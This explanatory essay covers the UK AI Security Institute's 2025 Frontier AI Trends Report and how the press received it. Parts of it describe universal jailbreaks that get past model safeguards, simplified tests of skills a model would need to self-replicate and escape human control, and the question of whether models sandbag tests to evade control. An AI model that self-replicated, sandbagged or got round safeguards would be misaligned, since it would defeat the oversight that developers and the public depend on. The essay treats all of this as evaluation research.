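# How the UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 Frontier AI Trends Report was received

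## What the report measured and what it said about its own limits

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the British government that tests advanced AI models for abilities that could threaten national security or public safety. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, was its first public analysis of how the results had changed over two years of testing. The report deals mainly with what frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, can do in cyber security, biology and chemistry. Other chapters cover the protections that companies build around their models, the skills a model would need to escape human control, and people's use of chatbots for political information and emotional support. The government's press release highlighted a few of the report's figures, which measure quite different things.

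### AISI and its access to models

AISI grew out of a government team called the Frontier AI Taskforce. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute on 26 October 2023 under its original name, the AI Safety Institute. A week later, Michelle Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, told a House of Lords committee that it would give the taskforce a more permanent structure. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The institute would not regulate, take responsibility for decisions to release a model, or declare any system safe. Ministers acknowledged at the time that tests might fail to find the limits of what a model can do.

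The institute took its present name on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, by then the technology secretary, spoke at the Munich Security Conference. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The founding paper had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the things to test. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and the 2025 report still covered social questions, in a chapter on political persuasion, emotional dependence and AI agents in finance.

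AISI can test a model before release only if the company agrees. AISI traces this arrangement to the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, where Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading companies agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. By February 2024 it had begun testing models before their release. In *Our 2025 year in review*, AISI's director, Adam Beaumont (2025), also mentions government agreements with Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with the institute. These arrangements give AISI no legal right to test models. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in British AI policy.

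The results also depend on what the companies provide. AISI tests a "checkpoint", a saved version of the model, through an API, an interface for sending it requests. The checkpoint sometimes arrives before the public release and sometimes has different safeguards from the public version. AISI often cannot fine-tune the model (train it further on a particular task), though a determined attacker with the right access might do so.

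As AISI acknowledges in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, most results stayed with government and the companies until December 2025. But AISI had published evaluations of some named models in late 2024, including OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The report was new in that it put two years of results on a common time axis.

### How AISI makes a trend line

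The report draws on tests of more than 30 systems and focuses on large language models that companies released between 2022 and October 2025. AISI began testing only in November 2023, so the earliest points on its charts come from older models that it tested retrospectively. It pooled the results without labelling models or companies, which some readers objected to. AISI also tested some open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

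For most of the capability charts, AISI gives a model a set of tasks and runs each task ten times, unless a caption gives another number. A model that succeeds in three runs out of ten has a success rate of 0.3 on that task. AISI averages these rates across the set to get a single score, which it plots at the model's first release date. A stepped line shows the best score so far. It rises when a new model beats every earlier one and otherwise stays flat, so it doesn't show how a typical model performs.

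AISI calculated the error bars by dividing the standard deviation of the task success rates by the square root of the number of tasks. For example, with 25 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error would be 0.4 divided by 5, or 8 percentage points. This estimates how much the score might change if AISI had written a different set of similar tasks. It doesn't measure whether such tasks resemble a real network intrusion or real laboratory work.

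For some models released before 2025, AISI tested a later checkpoint but plotted the score at the original release date. If the later checkpoints were better, the early scores are slightly too high and progress looks slightly slower than it was.

Many of the biology and chemistry charts show scores relative to an expert baseline, which is the score of human specialists on the same test. On AISI's biology questions, the specialists scored 38%, and the best models now score up to 60% more than that. This is a relative increase, so the best models score up to about 61% on the test, not 98%. The specialists held PhDs or had equivalent professional experience, such as four or more years in biosecurity policy. Language models grade at least some of these tests, and AISI says its work to check their reliability is unfinished.

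AISI uses two other measures for cyber tasks. The first is a difficulty scale with the levels technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. In the glossary, AISI defines apprentice level as one to three years of professional experience and expert level as at least ten. The executive summary gives apprentice level as less than one year, which is hard to reconcile with the glossary. The second measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. The doubling time is how long the time horizon takes to double. The human times used in the report's cyber chart are experts' estimates.

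### The headline figures

Several of the best-known numbers come from safeguard tests and an uplift study rather than from trend lines. Safeguards are the measures a company uses to stop its model from helping with harmful requests. To test them, AISI employs red-teamers, who play the attacker, and records how long they take to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards across many harmful requests. The finding about novices and laboratory protocols comes from the uplift study, an experiment that compares people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet.

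AISI reports the result of that experiment as an odds ratio, which is the odds of success in one group divided by the odds in the other. Odds are the number of successes per failure. In a hypothetical case where 20% of the internet group wrote a workable protocol, their odds would be one to four. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 would give the AI group a success rate of about 54%, which is 2.7 times the internet group's rate rather than 4.7 times.

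The figures below are from AISI, with the emotional-support survey as given in AISI's summary of its findings.

| Headline figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks: 50%, up from under 9% in late 2023 | Average success rate of the best models in the third quarter of 2025 |
| Cyber time horizon: doubles roughly every eight months | Growth in the length of task that models complete half the time, from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025 |
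| Hour-long software tasks: 42%, up from under 5% in late 2023 | Average success rate in mid-2025 on well-defined tasks that would take a human expert more than an hour |
| Biology questions: up to 60% above experts | Score on more than 280 open-ended questions, relative to an expert score of 38%; on a similar chemistry test models passed the experts' 48% in late 2024 |
| Laboratory troubleshooting: almost 90% above experts | Score on written questions about experiments that go wrong, relative to expert scores of 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry |
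| Protocols by non-experts: odds ratio of 4.7 | Odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, with AI against internet only; confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9 |
| Jailbreaks: about 40 times more effort | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse: 10 minutes on one model, over seven hours on another that came out six months later |
| Self-replication: from under 5% to over 60% | Best models' average success on 11 simplified tasks that test skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers, early 2023 against mid-2025 |
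| Emotional support: 33% | Share of 2,028 UK survey participants who had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily |

The rows are not equally strong evidence of a trend. The cyber and software figures come from repeated tests of a series of models, while the jailbreak comparison covers only two models and the survey figure is a single measurement. The report's executive summary gives the survey figure as "over a third" of UK citizens, although 33% is slightly less than a third.

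### Caveats that pull in opposite directions

AISI put its warnings in a short passage near the front of the report and in an appendix. The plainest warning is that nobody should read the report as a forecast. This is slightly at odds with the introduction, where AISI calls it plausible that the trend will lead, in the coming years, to artificial general intelligence, a system that matches or surpasses people at most cognitive tasks. AISI perhaps states its position most fairly in its shorter summary, where it writes that the trends are not guaranteed to continue, but "we must take seriously the possibility that they will". A doubling time describes the past, but readers are easily tempted to extend the curve, and AISI did not entirely discourage them.

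The results are also a snapshot and may leave out very recent models. AISI promised regular editions, but as of late November 2026 its blog listed no second one. AISI published newer measurements in separate posts, many about named models.

Other caveats suggest the report may overstate how dangerous AI is. AISI warns that performance in controlled tests may not carry over to real settings, where cost, delay and the difficulty of integrating a model with other systems all matter. The self-replication tasks are simplified versions of the real actions, and a real attempt would require completing several of them in sequence without being detected. In the jailbreak tests, AISI measured whether a model complied with a harmful request, but not whether the answer was correct or whether a novice could have used it.

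It is equally reasonable to criticise the report for underestimating the most that models can do. AISI acknowledges that it may do so, because it often lacks fine-tuning access, gives models less computing time than they could use, and does not always build a tailored scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and break a job into steps. In one experiment in the report, AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold for a single model and raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. With the improved scaffold, the model also reached a 25% success rate using about 13% of the tokens (the units of text a model processes) that it had needed before.

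Later AISI work strengthened this caveat. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) explains that AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when estimating time horizons, so that results stay comparable, and that this limit understates what the models can do. In larger simulated attacks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and thought performance would probably still improve beyond that. *More compute, more capability* (2026) adds that raising such limits also changes how fast the frontier appears to move, so the measured rate of progress is open to doubt as well as the measured level. However, the May post also gives reasons why the simulated attacks could overstate real-world capability, since they took place on small networks with no defenders and began after the attacker had already got in.

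These warnings concern different quantities, so they do not simply cancel out. The limits on computing time and scaffolding concern capability, or what a model could do if someone pushed it as hard as possible. The gap between test and real use concerns the step from capability to harm. AISI could have underestimated capability while its readers take for granted that capability leads to harm, so anyone who accuses the report of exaggeration or complacency needs to make clear which of the two they mean. The government made the same distinction in its press release when it denied that the report was an assessment of real-world risk.

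Outsiders can do little to work out which error is larger. AISI withheld the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, and without model names nobody can compare most of its scores with other tests of the same systems. Some of the testing materials are public, including a paper on the self-replication tasks and an open-source version of the framework for the cyber tests. The biology and chemistry questions are private, so outsiders can judge those results only from the scores, the expert baselines and AISI's description of its method.

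## How the government presented the report and what the press led with

The government and AISI introduced the report to the public through four texts: its executive summary, an AISI blog post highlighting five findings, a press release and a factsheet. All four are based on the same tests but put different results first. Many journalists followed one text closely, so readers can often tell from an article's wording which text its headline came from.

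### Capabilities first or safeguards first

AISI opened the executive summary with capabilities, claiming that performance in some areas doubles every eight months and that models are rapidly passing expert baselines. Two paragraphs of figures on cyber security, software, chemistry and biology come before any mention of safeguards, and the heading on safeguards refers to both their improvement and the vulnerabilities that remain. The summary then covers the skills a model would need to evade human control, the effects on society, and the narrowing gap between open and closed models.

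AISI kept roughly this order in its blog post, though it started with biology and chemistry rather than cyber security. The main change came at the end, where emotional support became the fifth headline finding, with its own heading. In the executive summary it had taken up half a sentence, next to political persuasion and AI agents in finance.

The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, has the word "capabilities" in its full title, but its first finding is that safeguards are improving. The government acknowledged that every system remained open to some form of bypass and that protection varied across companies, but did so in a subordinate clause of a sentence that ends with "huge strides are being made". It then called the jailbreak result a "roughly 40-fold improvement", whereas AISI had described a difference in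 effort between two models. The capability figures come further down, in a list.

The press release left out the emotional-support survey, the research on persuasion, the gap between open and closed models and the self-replication scores. On autonomy, the government mentioned only "early signs" in controlled experiments and added that no model "showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour". AISI made the narrower claim that it had no evidence of models trying, unprompted, to copy themselves or to sandbag (deliberately underperform in a test).

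Still, the UK government said in its press release that the report was not an assessment of real-world risk, which is the bluntest disclaimer in any of the four texts. Unfortunately, it comes in the second-to-last paragraph, which a journalist short of space is likely to cut.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) consists of four questions and answers and contains no test results. The longest answer lists what the government was already doing about AI risk, such as funding research and letting regulators respond to particular uses of AI instead of imposing "rigid, one-size-fits-all rules". The factsheet also mentions preparing for "rapid transformative impacts" on society and national security, which is stronger language about the future than anything in the press release. According to the factsheet, the report would inform policy decisions, but the government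 didn't name any.

The two people quoted in the press release also emphasised different things. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the report showed "how seriously the UK takes the responsible development of AI". He talked about finding and fixing vulnerabilities, building scientific capability inside government and unlocking growth, but did not mention any of the report's results. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, called the report the most robust public evidence from a government body on how quickly frontier AI was advancing.

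Leung also spoke to reporters. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes Leung saying that AI development "continues to be very, very fast". Leung called the improvement in safeguards "a really positive story", but added that there were many things worth monitoring. The executive summary follows a similar order, with speed first and safeguards as the good news. Leung is also the prime minister's AI adviser, so the difference in emphasis does not divide neatly between scientists and politicians.

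The government probably started with safeguards because ministers could most easily present that result as an achievement of the institute, since AISI's testers find weaknesses and companies repair them. The press release includes the main caveat about jailbreaks, and a careful reader would not conclude that the problem was solved, but it is more reassuring at first than the executive summary.

### Which outlets followed which text

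AISI wrote that expert-level cyber tasks typically require *over* ten years of experience. The press release changed this to "up to 10 years", which makes the tasks sound easier. Several articles then used that phrase, which helps to trace their coverage to the press release.

It appears in Greenberg's *AI Security Institute Reveals Capabilities of Advanced AI*, an article on the technology news site DIGIT that reproduces most of the press release almost word for word. It also appears in CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* and Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, the two articles that put improving safeguards in the headline. Computer Weekly was somewhat more guarded, writing that AISI "claims" safeguards are improving and that some models "supposedly" outperform researchers with PhDs. But it presented the findings in the government's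 order, and it widened the jailbreak comparison from "between model generations" to "across multiple model generations", although AISI had compared only two models.

Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities* has a headline about capabilities, but all its figures appear in the press release. It repeated the forty-fold improvement in safeguards but left out that AISI had broken into every system it tested. This omission is probably the most misleading change any outlet made to the government's account of safeguards.

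No outlet that worked mainly from AISI's own texts led with improving safeguards. Transformer, a publication about AI, led with the risk that novices could carry out dangerous laboratory work, and put self-replication in the line below. It quoted AISI's view that some barriers that limit risky research to trained specialists "are eroding", and left what it called the "comforting findings" until near the end. It treated an odds ratio as a probability in its figure for novices, but kept AISI's main reservations about self-replication.

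The most pessimistic headline was *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* (Werner, 2025), published by BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems. The article said that safeguards "continue to lag behind growing risks". AISI did not compare the two speeds, and its data do not seem to allow it. The best-known figures for safeguards and capabilities measure different things, so they do not show that safeguards are advancing faster, even though the first rose 40-fold in six months and the second doubled in eight. Werner's claim is easier to defend as a judgement that the protections are inadequate, because AISI found a jailbreak for every system it tested and found that more capable models do not necessarily have better safeguards.

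Other outlets combined sources or compressed them too far:

- MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) has perhaps the most balanced headline. In the summary below it, however, MLex, a regulatory news service, wrote that breaking in took 40 times longer "than two years ago", which turns a comparison of two models into a two-year trend.
- Hyperight's *AI Security Institute Reveals Most Advanced AI Now Surpasses PhD Experts* gives the rise in apprentice-level cyber success as 10% to 50% "in just one year". The starting figure matches AISI's executive summary, which dates it to early 2024, so the rise took about a year and a half.
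- techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from a trade body for technology companies, goes through the report section by section with page numbers. It is the fullest of these accounts, although its line about no "harmful or spontaneous behaviour" comes from the press release.
- The law firm CMS took a different angle a month later. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) answers its own question in the first paragraph: models can do so when prompted, but AISI had no evidence of them doing it spontaneously. CMS also credited the report with recommending that buyers of AI look for evaluation evidence and resistance to jailbreaks. AISI's conclusion contains no advice on procurement.

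The remaining headlines were about emotional support. The Guardian, the only national newspaper in this group, led with the finding that a third of UK citizens had used AI for it. So did the American technology site eWeek, in *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* (2025), and the news pages of the email provider GMX, in *A third of Brits use AI for emotional support*. The government's press release did not mention emotional support, though GMX's article quoted Leung's statement in the release about the speed of AI progress.

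| Outlet | Headline finding | Caveats kept | Caveats dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dangerous lab work becomes accessible to novices | Self-replication unlikely in real conditions; every system jailbroken | Wide confidence interval on the novice result |
| Computer Weekly | Safeguards are improving | Every system vulnerable; signs of autonomy only in controlled tests | Jailbreak comparison covers two models |
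| CIR Magazine | Safeguards are improving | Every system vulnerable | Results come from controlled tests |
| Greenberg, DIGIT | AISI reveals AI capabilities | Every system vulnerable; signs of autonomy only in controlled tests | Not an assessment of real-world risk |
| Digital Watch | Capabilities are advancing rapidly | Knowledge tests were controlled | Every system vulnerable |
| MLex | Capabilities are improving, models still vulnerable | Every model vulnerable | Jailbreak comparison covers six months |
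| Werner, BABL AI | Capabilities are outrunning safeguards | Not a prediction; safeguards uneven; self-replication tests simplified | Troubleshooting scores come from written questions |
| Hyperight | AI surpasses PhD experts | Every system vulnerable; no spontaneous self-replication | Self-replication tests simplified |
| techUK | AISI releases its first trends report | Self-replication unlikely in real conditions; safeguards uneven | Not a forecast |
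| CMS | Models may underperform on purpose | No evidence of spontaneous sandbagging | AISI's monitors could miss it |
| eWeek | A third of citizens use AI for therapy | Sample size; weekly and daily use | Many users report positive experiences |
| GMX | A third of Britons use AI for emotional support | Many users report positive experiences | Few people do so weekly or daily |

Most outlets included the specific caveat to the finding they reported, such as the jailbreaks that qualify the good news on safeguards, but they mostly left out the general warnings. Of the twelve outlets in the table, only BABL AI told its readers that the report was not meant to predict the future, and none repeated the government's statement that the report was not an assessment of real-world risk. Greenberg copied nearly everything in the press release before the paragraph containing that statement, then stopped.

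### The emotional-support survey

The 33% figure comes from an experiment, though the headlines don't suggest this. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the same percentages from the same number of people. The researchers, several of them at AISI, put the question to 2,028 UK adults at the start of the experiment, in which participants talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

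The sample was representative of the census, but its attitudes to chatbots may not have been representative. People who dislike talking to AI may have been less willing to sign up for a month of it, in which case 33% would be somewhat too high. Sampling error adds about two percentage points of uncertainty in either direction. The executive summary's "over a third" is a careless description of 33%, but the difference is unimportant because it is much smaller than the sampling error.

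The wording matters more, because Kirk and colleagues counted anyone who had used AI for "companionship, social interaction or emotional support" in the past year. Someone who chatted to a bot once out of boredom could count the same as someone who turned to it every night in distress. AISI shortened the category to "emotional purposes" in one sentence of the report, although the caption beside it lists all three uses. GMX's headline mentions only emotional support, and eWeek's mentions therapy.

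About 160 people (8%) used AI in this way weekly, and about 80 (4%) did so daily. Even if these groups do not overlap, nearly two thirds of the 33% who used AI in this way did so less than once a week. Use was concentrated among younger people and heavy users of AI. Most had turned to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and only 5% to products designed for companionship. GMX seems to have misread this last result. It wrote that a majority of the 2,000 people surveyed were turning to AI for social and emotional interactions, which contradicts the 33% it gave in the previous sentence.

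eWeek listed companionship and social interaction correctly in the body of its article, but by then it had already told readers that a large number of people had "turned to AI for therapy". It rounded the 8% up to "nearly 10%" and wrote of a "hidden mental health crisis". Much of the alarming detail comes from other research, including a Youth Endowment Fund study of teenagers, whereas AISI's survey covered only adults.

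Surveys that asked different questions got different results. NCPS, a professional body for counsellors, discussed an Ipsos poll in which 18% of adults had sought personal advice from AI and 9% described it as a substitute for counselling. The 9% figure is the closest match for the claim in eWeek's headline, but is less than a third of the headline's figure. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* gives a figure of 31% for personal and emotional support, but only among regular users of language models. Samaritans' *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing* cites a finding from the charity Mental Health UK that 37% of adults had used a chatbot for their mental health or wellbeing. A third of British adults may therefore use AI for something they would call mental health support, but AISI's survey didn't measure this.

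The experiment also tested whether these conversations do people any good. Kirk and colleagues made five versions of an open-weight model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, and randomly assigned participants to them. In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Yet participants' sadness at ending the conversations grew over the month, and grew faster with the warmer versions. The researchers found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health after four weeks. AISI said in the report that it had run such trials but did not include these results, and neither eWeek nor GMX reported them.

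AISI offered an analysis of Reddit posts as evidence of dependence. During one outage of Character.AI, a companion app, posts in a forum for its users rose to more than 30 times the usual hourly number, and many people described anxiety or disturbed sleep. The usual number was about 33, so the surge amounted to roughly a thousand posts an hour in a community of about 2.5 million. Some users were clearly upset, but the people who post during an outage are not a random sample, and the numbers are weak evidence of how common dependence is.

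### What the coverage can show about public opinion

The sample of thirteen outlets is small and uneven. All the articles are in English, most come from trade or specialist publications, and one is largely a reprint. They are reasonable evidence of how the government's framing spread and which findings editors considered newsworthy, but poor evidence of what the public thought. An editor may choose the emotional-support figure because it is easy to understand, even if readers are no more worried about it than about cyber-attacks.

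No UK poll seems to have asked people whether they had heard of the report, or even of AISI. Polls on AI in general cannot show whether the public noticed it. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* found that 52% of UK adults surveyed in June 2026 thought AI had more risks than benefits, up from 48% in October 2023. The report came out between those dates, but so did much other AI news, and nothing links the four-point rise to the report.

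The nearest thing to a measure of awareness comes from Australia, where only 9% of people had heard of their country's AI Safety Institute or its National AI Plan, according to Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026). Awareness of a single technical report in Britain may well be lower, though a poll about different institutions in another country is weak evidence for that.

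## The cyber trend: doubling every eight months

The report's main cyber figures were the rise in models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks, from under 9% in late 2023 to about 50%, and a time horizon that doubled roughly every eight months. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete any expert-level task. AISI used a disputed method to calculate the doubling time, and within months it had cut its estimate almost in half.

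### Working out the doubling time

AISI took the method from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's success rate usually falls as tasks get longer. The evaluator fits a curve to the success rates, and the task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. Repeating this for a series of leading models shows how fast the horizon is growing.

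AISI's horizon grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025, over about 30 months. Growth from exactly ten minutes to exactly one hour would take 2.6 doublings, or one every 11.6 months, so the endpoints alone show only that the doubling time was under a year. The eight-month figure comes from AISI's chart of individual models. Thirty months at that rate is 3.75 doublings, or about 13-fold growth. A horizon of an hour at the end would then imply about four and a half minutes at the start, which fits AISI's figure of under ten minutes.

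AISI also called eight months an "estimated upper bound", meaning that the true doubling time could be shorter but was probably not longer. A shorter doubling time would mean faster growth. If the doubling time had been six months, the horizon would have grown 32-fold over the same period. The report does not explain why AISI considered the figure an upper bound.

A model's time horizon measures how much human labour it can replace half the time. A one-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can work alone for an hour, because it usually works much faster than a person. It also doesn't mean that anyone can safely hand the model any one-hour job, and some jobs are only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more. In January 2026, METR (2026) published a note by one of its method's main authors, who was worried about both misreadings.

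### How the claim changed in the retelling

AISI itself gives the loosest version of the claim. Its executive summary begins by stating that "performance in some areas is doubling every eight months", and only a few sentences later explains that this refers to the length of cyber tasks. "Performance" suggests a score, but a score can't keep doubling. The success rate on apprentice-level tasks was 50%, so it could double only once more. When the length of tasks that models can complete doubles from one hour to two, their average score on a fixed set of tasks may rise by only a few points.

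AISI had some grounds for leaving out the word "cyber". It reported that doubling times in other domains were similar, citing METR's research on mathematics, competitive programming and visual computer use. However, models' abilities can differ greatly between domains even when growth rates are similar. According to METR, time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because the models were poor at interpreting what was on the screen.

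The UK government's press release was more accurate on this point than the first lines of AISI's summary. It referred to the duration of "some cyber tasks" that AI could complete without human direction, and Computer Weekly kept nearly all of that wording. Both the press release and Computer Weekly left out that eight months was an upper bound, meaning that AISI thought progress might be faster.

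The press release was wrong to say "up to 10 years" of experience, which describes AISI's practitioner level (three to ten years), one below the level the model had reached. But the government did refer to a single "expert level cyber task", while AISI wrote in its list of milestones that models had started completing expert-level tasks in 2025, "up from apprentice-level" in 2023. This makes it sound as if models mastered each level before moving to the next, but in late 2023 they still failed more than nine in ten apprentice-level tasks. A model also needed to solve only one expert-level task to meet the 2025 milestone.

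### The case that the trend overstates the threat

AISI's cyber tasks are much simpler than a real attack. A model typically has to exploit a weakness in a simulated system to find a "flag", a short string of text hidden there. AISI explained in May 2026 that these self-contained tasks test skills such as reverse engineering and web exploitation, and cover only some of the abilities relevant to a real attack. An attacker would also have to combine many such steps without anyone noticing.

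The report included one test closer to this, and models did poorly on it. AISI built a cyber range, a network of computers that imitates a target, with nine flags along the route of an attack. It published results for the first three. Models were increasingly able to capture the first, which was the easiest, but success rates on the second and third remained low. AISI scored each flag separately, so the results do not show whether a model could get from one to the next. AISI concluded that models "still struggle" with realistic multi-stage challenges. This was probably the best evidence in the report against an alarming reading of the cyber trend, and the press release did not mention it.

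Nathan Witkin raised a more fundamental objection in *Against the METR graph*, an essay Transformer published in January 2026. The essay criticises METR's benchmark of software tasks and does not mention AISI. It is relevant because AISI used METR's method, though with different tasks and human completion times.

Witkin's first complaint is that METR's tasks are unrealistic, as METR acknowledged. The tasks are scored automatically, rarely penalize a single mistake and involve no other people or AI agents. METR rated its tasks for "messiness", and no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half. Many of the tasks may also have been in the models' training data. Witkin estimated that about a third of the tasks in METR's main dataset had public solutions.

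But Witkin is most critical of the human times. METR recruited its testers mainly through its employees' professional networks, and Witkin calculates that it got about three successful attempts per task. It paid them by the hour, with a bonus for the fastest, so most had a financial reason to work slowly. They also lacked background knowledge. On a handful of problems from METR's own code, METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the outside testers. If the human times are too long, the models' time horizons are overstated.

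The usual reply is that such errors affect the level but not the trend. Suppose every human time in AISI's data were five times too long. The horizon would then have grown from just under a minute to 12 minutes, which is still 13-fold growth, or a doubling every eight months. But Witkin makes the good point that the errors are unlikely to be uniform, because specialist knowledge probably saves more time on long tasks than on short ones. If AISI's one-hour tasks really took an expert 20 minutes, but its estimates for the shortest tasks were right, the horizon would have grown about 4.5-fold and the doubling time would be almost 14 months.

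METR's note contains a partial defence, though it does not mention Witkin. METR's tasks range from about a second to many hours, roughly a 10,000-fold span, so even errors that grow with task length should not change the doubling time much. A threefold error at the long end would remove only about an eighth of the doublings across that span. The note's author still stands by the long-run trend of one doubling every six to seven months, but concedes that most of the longer tasks had no human times, which could distort estimates of how much progress accelerated in 2025. The individual measurements are also very imprecise; METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

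This defence is weaker for AISI's December 2025 figure. AISI's horizon grew only about 13-fold over the period, so a threefold error at one end matters a great deal. Witkin's complaint about hourly pay does not apply, though, because the times in AISI's chart were experts' estimates. Those estimates could have been too long or too short, and readers could not check them from the report. By May 2026, AISI had timed people on over a third of its tasks.

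*How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had just 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which leading models' horizons fell in 2025. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's horizons at 80% success are about ten times too long, because the method ignores how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. But it also finds that correcting this would shift forecasts of future AI by no more than about a year. The objection therefore supports Witkin much more on how capable models are than on how fast they are improving.

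### The case that it understates the threat

The measured level may also be too low. In AISI's scaffold experiment, two weeks' work raised one model's cyber score by nearly 10 percentage points, and a well-funded attacker could spend much longer.

The experiment also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. Such a cap made little difference to older models. In research with the security company Irregular in early 2026, AISI explained that many of them lost track of what they were doing or failed to recover from mistakes, so a bigger budget mostly just cost more. Newer models do use the extra budget. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI paper on seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found that each tenfold increase in tokens brought roughly the same gain in performance, with no sign of a plateau.

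AISI's best-known cyber range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to the AI news site The Decoder, no model that AISI tested could solve it with fewer than 30 million tokens, which is 12 times the cap in the scaffold experiment. A model that fails a long task under a small token cap may therefore be able to complete it with more tokens.

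If newer models gain more from extra computing, a fixed cap limits them more than older ones, and the measured doubling time comes out too long. This is a plausible reason to treat eight months as an upper bound, although AISI did not offer it in the report.

### New estimates in 2026

By February 2026, AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. It published the new figure in May, along with results for two newer models that had already exceeded that trend. AISI now used a stricter test, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. This does not explain the change, because its earlier estimate was eight months at both 50% and 80% success rates.

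The starting dates might explain some of the difference. The report's chart began in early 2023, whereas the 4.7-month estimate began in late 2024, when companies started releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Progress may have sped up then, and the report's longer average would have hidden it. An independent study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a similar pattern using METR's method and ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives the study's estimated doubling times as 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

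| Estimate | Tasks and period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, December 2025 | Cyber, early 2023 to mid-2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | Mostly software and research, long-run trend | 6 to 7 months | 3.3-fold to 4-fold |
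| AISI's calculation from METR's results | Software, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

AISI's new estimate did not depend heavily on any one model. Leaving out any single model gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and few measurements of how long people took to complete them, so Witkin's objection about long tasks still partly holds.

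The two newer models were Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Extending the December trend to May 2026 would have put the horizon at about two and a half hours. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks in every run, even with the 2.5-million-token cap. GPT-5.5 completed five of them in every run with the cap, and the sixth in every run once AISI removed it. The longest task in the set was 12 hours, so AISI could no longer tell where these models would start to fail. The human completion times would have to be wrong by a large factor for this result to fit the report's trend.

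Scores on the graded tasks also rose. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model had been able to complete before April 2025. UC Today, a workplace technology site, put Mythos Preview's score on apprentice-level tasks at over 85%, compared with 50% in the report, and said other leading models were close behind. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt in the expert-level tests, so some of the rise since 2025 may come from letting models use more tokens.

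The strongest evidence against the sceptics' view came from the simulated attacks, where the report had found models weakest. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. A later version completed it in six of ten attempts, and also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. But these networks were small and undefended and contained deliberate weaknesses, so a sceptic could still reasonably have said in May that AI had succeeded only against easy targets.

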